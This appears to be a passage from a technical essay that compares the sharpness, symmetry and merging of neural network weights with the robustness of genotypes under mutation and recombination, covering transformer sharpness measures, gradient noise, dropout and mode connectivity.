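These corrections matter most for transformers, whose attention layers have symmetries beyond simple rescaling. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) compared adaptive sharpness with their own measure, geodesic sharpness. Adaptive sharpness scales each perturbation to the size of the weight, which corrects only for rescaling. Geodesic sharpness also corrects for the invertible-matrix symmetry of attention. It is the largest increase in loss along curved paths that exclude movement between equivalent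 weights. In practice, they approximated these paths and tried two ways of measuring distance.

They then tested how well each measure predicted generalization, which they defined as the gap between test error and training error for the transformers and as the test loss for the diagonal linear networks. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that sharper networks always generalized worse and −1 means that they always generalized better.

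| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks, sparse target | −0.68 | −0.83 and −0.86 |
| 72 vision transformers, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 and −0.70 |
| 35 BERT language models, sentence-pair task | 0.06 | 0.28 and 0.38 |

Correcting for symmetry strengthened the correlation in every case, but the sign depended on the task. For vision transformers, the correlation of −0.71 means that the sharper model had the smaller generalization gap in about 85% of pairs. In the language models, flatter networks tended to do better. da Silva and colleagues cannot explain the change of sign and say that it limits the measure's use for prediction. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise reports that both sharp and flat models generalized perfectly on synthetic tasks, and suggests that sharpness reflects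 how complex the learned function is. Correcting for symmetry therefore revealed a relation between sharpness and generalization, but flatter networks did not always generalize better.

In *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, Miyagawa (2026) treats each set of equivalent weights as a single point and calculates sharpness in the space of these points. If SGD is stable near a perfect fit, meaning that a step does not increase the average squared distance from it, this corrected sharpness is at most 2B/η, where B is the batch size and η is the learning rate. Under further assumptions, low corrected sharpness limits how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input, which in turn limits the error on new data.

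To check the limit, Miyagawa trained a small ReLU network on 25 examples with nine learning rates and three batch sizes. Of the 27 combinations, 11 were stable, and all 11 satisfied the limit. The theorem guarantees this result, so the test mainly confirms the calculations.

A more serious problem is that the theorem describes an idealized SGD in which equivalent weights always take equivalent steps. In ordinary SGD they do not, as the different steps from (1, 1) and (2, 1/2) showed. The idealization therefore removes the effect by which noise separates equivalent weights.

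More generally, a fully corrected measure has the same value for all equivalent weights, so it cannot show which of them SGD has reached. It can help test only the stronger claim that noise selects among different functions.

### Finite sets and unbounded orbits

A set of equally fit genotypes has a definite size, so van Nimwegen and colleagues could calculate the average robustness over a whole neutral network of RNA sequences and compare it with the robustness of evolving populations.

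Weights often have no such baseline. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes the finitely many orderings of the neurons from the rescaling factors, each of which can be any positive number. No probability distribution can cover all these factors evenly, with every doubling equally likely. Whether SGD prefers some equivalent weights "more than chance would" therefore depends on an arbitrary definition of chance.

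The lack of bounds also means that weights under noise may never reach a long-run distribution. A population on a finite, connected neutral network always has one, but white noise can make weights drift along a rescaling symmetry forever. Even under gradient noise, the equilibrium can lie at infinity, as it does for weights in front of a normalization layer.

The contrast has exceptions. Rotations have bounded orbits, and genomes can become longer, which adds new genotypes. Computers also store weights with limited range and precision, but a standard 32-bit floating-point number can double about 250 times between its smallest and largest ordinary positive values, far more than would occur in normal training.

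### Noise that comes from the data

In the genetic models, the probability of a mutation does not depend on whether it would be useful. The environment can still affect which synonymous codons become common, because it determines which descendants survive. Stephens gives the example of a region of HIV that antibodies target, where mutations that change an amino acid are unusually common. He attributes this to induced symmetry breaking. Such changes may help the virus escape the antibodies, so evolution in this region may favour less robust codons, which easily mutate into codons for a different amino acid and so could leave more surviving descendants.

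Gradient noise depends on the data. Xu and colleagues point out that full-batch gradient descent on squared error depends only on the average target for each input, whereas SGD also depends on how much the targets vary around that average.

This variation also determines when low gradient noise means flatness. The formulas of Xu and colleagues imply that, in a well-trained network, the average squared gradient is at least the sharpness times the smallest variance of the label noise in any output direction, and at most the sharpness times the largest. If the smallest and largest variances are 1 and 1.1, minimizing gradient noise almost minimizes sharpness. If they are 0.0001 and 1, the limits differ by a factor of 10,000, so minimizing gradient noise may leave sharpness far from its minimum.

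Altenberg's proof that large populations become more robust also requires mutation to be equally likely in both directions. The bias toward robust solutions in evolution and the bias toward flat solutions in training both depend on the noise being even.

Uneven label noise can also make training unstable. Ziyin and colleagues calculated the sharpness that SGD would select in two-layer linear networks and compared it with the stability threshold of 2/η. The calculation roughly predicted which combinations of inputs and label noise would bring the networks to it.

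An environment that changes from one generation to the next may be a better biological counterpart of gradient noise than mutation is. Mutation creates variants, and selection then sorts them. In SGD, the noise is in the estimate of which direction is better, because each batch represents the task slightly differently. The evolutionary algorithm that approximates SGD in the theory of Kucharavy and colleagues has the same kind of noise, because it scores all mutations on one random batch.

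Mutation also continues after a population reaches a fitness peak, so the preference for robust genotypes lasts, whereas gradient noise can disappear once the network fits its training data perfectly.

### Dropout as a counterpart of recombination

Ordinary SGD has no counterpart to recombination. It averages the gradients of several examples, but computes them all at the same weights, so it never combines parts of two networks.

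Recombination also depends on the order of the sites, whereas the order of hidden neurons in a neural network is arbitrary. Stephens simulated 5,000 strings of eight bits whose fitness was the number of ones, so the positions of the ones did not affect fitness. But when every offspring came from recombination, pairs of ones at distant sites became more common than pairs at neighbouring sites, on average over 30 runs. A random cutting point is more likely to fall between distant sites, so recombination more often brings together ones from different parents at those sites.

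Dropout is the closest analogue of recombination within a single training run. At each step, it switches off a random selection of hidden neurons, often about half. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, who described the method in detail in 2014, motivated it by a theory of why sexual reproduction evolved. According to this theory, recombination breaks up groups of genes that work only together, and so favours genes that work well with many partners. Dropout should likewise favour neurons that do not depend on particular other neurons.

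A small linear network shows how this can break a tie. Suppose two hidden neurons contribute c₁ and c₂ to the output, and the target is 1. Dropout keeps each neuron with probability 1/2 and doubles the contributions of those it keeps, so the average output is still c₁ + c₂. The average squared error is

(1 − c₁ − c₂)² + c₁² + c₂²

Without dropout, two neurons contributing (1, 0) to the output give the same function and the same loss as two contributing (1/2, 1/2). With dropout, the error is 1 for the first network and 1/2 for the second, so dropout favours the network that uses both neurons. Dropout also changes the function, because the error is lowest when each neuron contributes 1/3, which gives an average output of 2/3 instead of 1.

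Dropout's effect resembles the advantage that recombination gives to genotypes that many pairs of viable parents can produce. However, dropout only removes parts of one network, so it is closer to a set of random deletions. Training minimizes the average loss over these deletions, much as evolution strategies optimize the average score of randomly perturbed copies.

SGD with dropout should also continue to shrink the imbalance between each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Random deletions keep the batch gradients from vanishing, even if the targets contain no noise, so the calculation from the two-weight model still applies. The extra terms in the error do not favour balanced weights directly, because a neuron's contribution is the product of its incoming and outgoing weights.

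### Averaging and merging networks

Joining parts of separate networks is closer to recombination, but it can fail when the networks have different but equivalent weights. The settings (u, w) = (2, 1/2) and (1/2, 2) both have the product 1. Taking u from the first and w from the second gives a product of 4, and the opposite exchange gives 1/4. The parents are equally good, but all their mixed offspring are bad, as with the genotypes 00 and 11 in Stephens's example of unstable balance. If a population of such networks recombined repeatedly, selection would favour networks that shared the same ratio of u to w. That ratio could take any value, depending on chance and the starting population, whereas gradient noise in ordinary SGD leads specifically to equal weights.

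Averaging the weights is gentler. If two settings both have the product 1 and their values of u differ by a factor r, the product of their average is

(2 + r + 1/r)/4

For r = 1.2, this is 1.008, so the average is almost as good as its parents. For r = 100, it is 25.5.

Averaging therefore works best for networks that are already close, such as successive weight settings late in one training run. It can also work for networks trained from a shared starting point. Wortsman and colleagues reported in 2022 that averaging several fine-tuned models improved accuracy. The 72 vision transformers that da Silva and colleagues tested came from this work. All had started from the same pretrained network, so a given neuron began with the same role in each, much as members of a species inherit corresponding genes at the same places on their chromosomes.

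Separately trained networks have no such correspondence between their neurons. Suppose network A has two hidden neurons that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is their sum, |x|. Network B has the same neurons in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks' incoming weights gives 0 for both neurons, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input. If B's neurons are swapped before averaging, the merged network is identical to A and computes |x|.

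Researchers test for such mismatches by measuring the loss along the straight line between the weights of two trained networks. The barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a linear interpolation between the two networks' final losses. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), low-loss lines are typically absent between raw weights but often appear once symmetries are taken into account. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes parameter symmetry as a major practical obstacle and reports a shift from solving for the match between each pair of networks separately to training models that predict it.

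Reordering neurons is often not enough to align two transformers. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also match the attention heads and rotate the residual stream, which carries activity through all the layers. They compare heads by their query-key and value-output matrix products, which stay the same under the invertible-matrix symmetry. With these methods, they found the first straight paths with low or zero loss barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between independently trained GPT-2 models.

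Exact symmetries do not account for all of the mismatch. Theus and colleagues improved their results further by matching one neuron to a mixture of several, which does not preserve the function exactly. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cautions that straight low-loss paths do not always exist outside computer vision, and derives theoretical cases in which they fail.

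Gradient noise might make merging easier. After the neurons of two ReLU networks are matched, their incoming and outgoing weights can still differ by a rescaling factor r, which can create a loss barrier of any height. If persistent noise has brought both networks to the same balance, r is 1 and this part of the barrier disappears. Differences in order and sign would remain. For example, the weight pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are equally balanced but average to (0, 0). This prediction follows from the theory of noise equilibria and would need testing by comparing merged SGD networks with merged full-batch networks.

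Recombination happens in every generation, so genotypes that produce viable offspring with many partners become more common. Even successful merging usually cannot influence which weights training reaches, because it happens once, after training. To imitate the effect of recombination on robustness, a training procedure would have to merge networks repeatedly, discard the merged networks that perform badly, and continue training with the rest.
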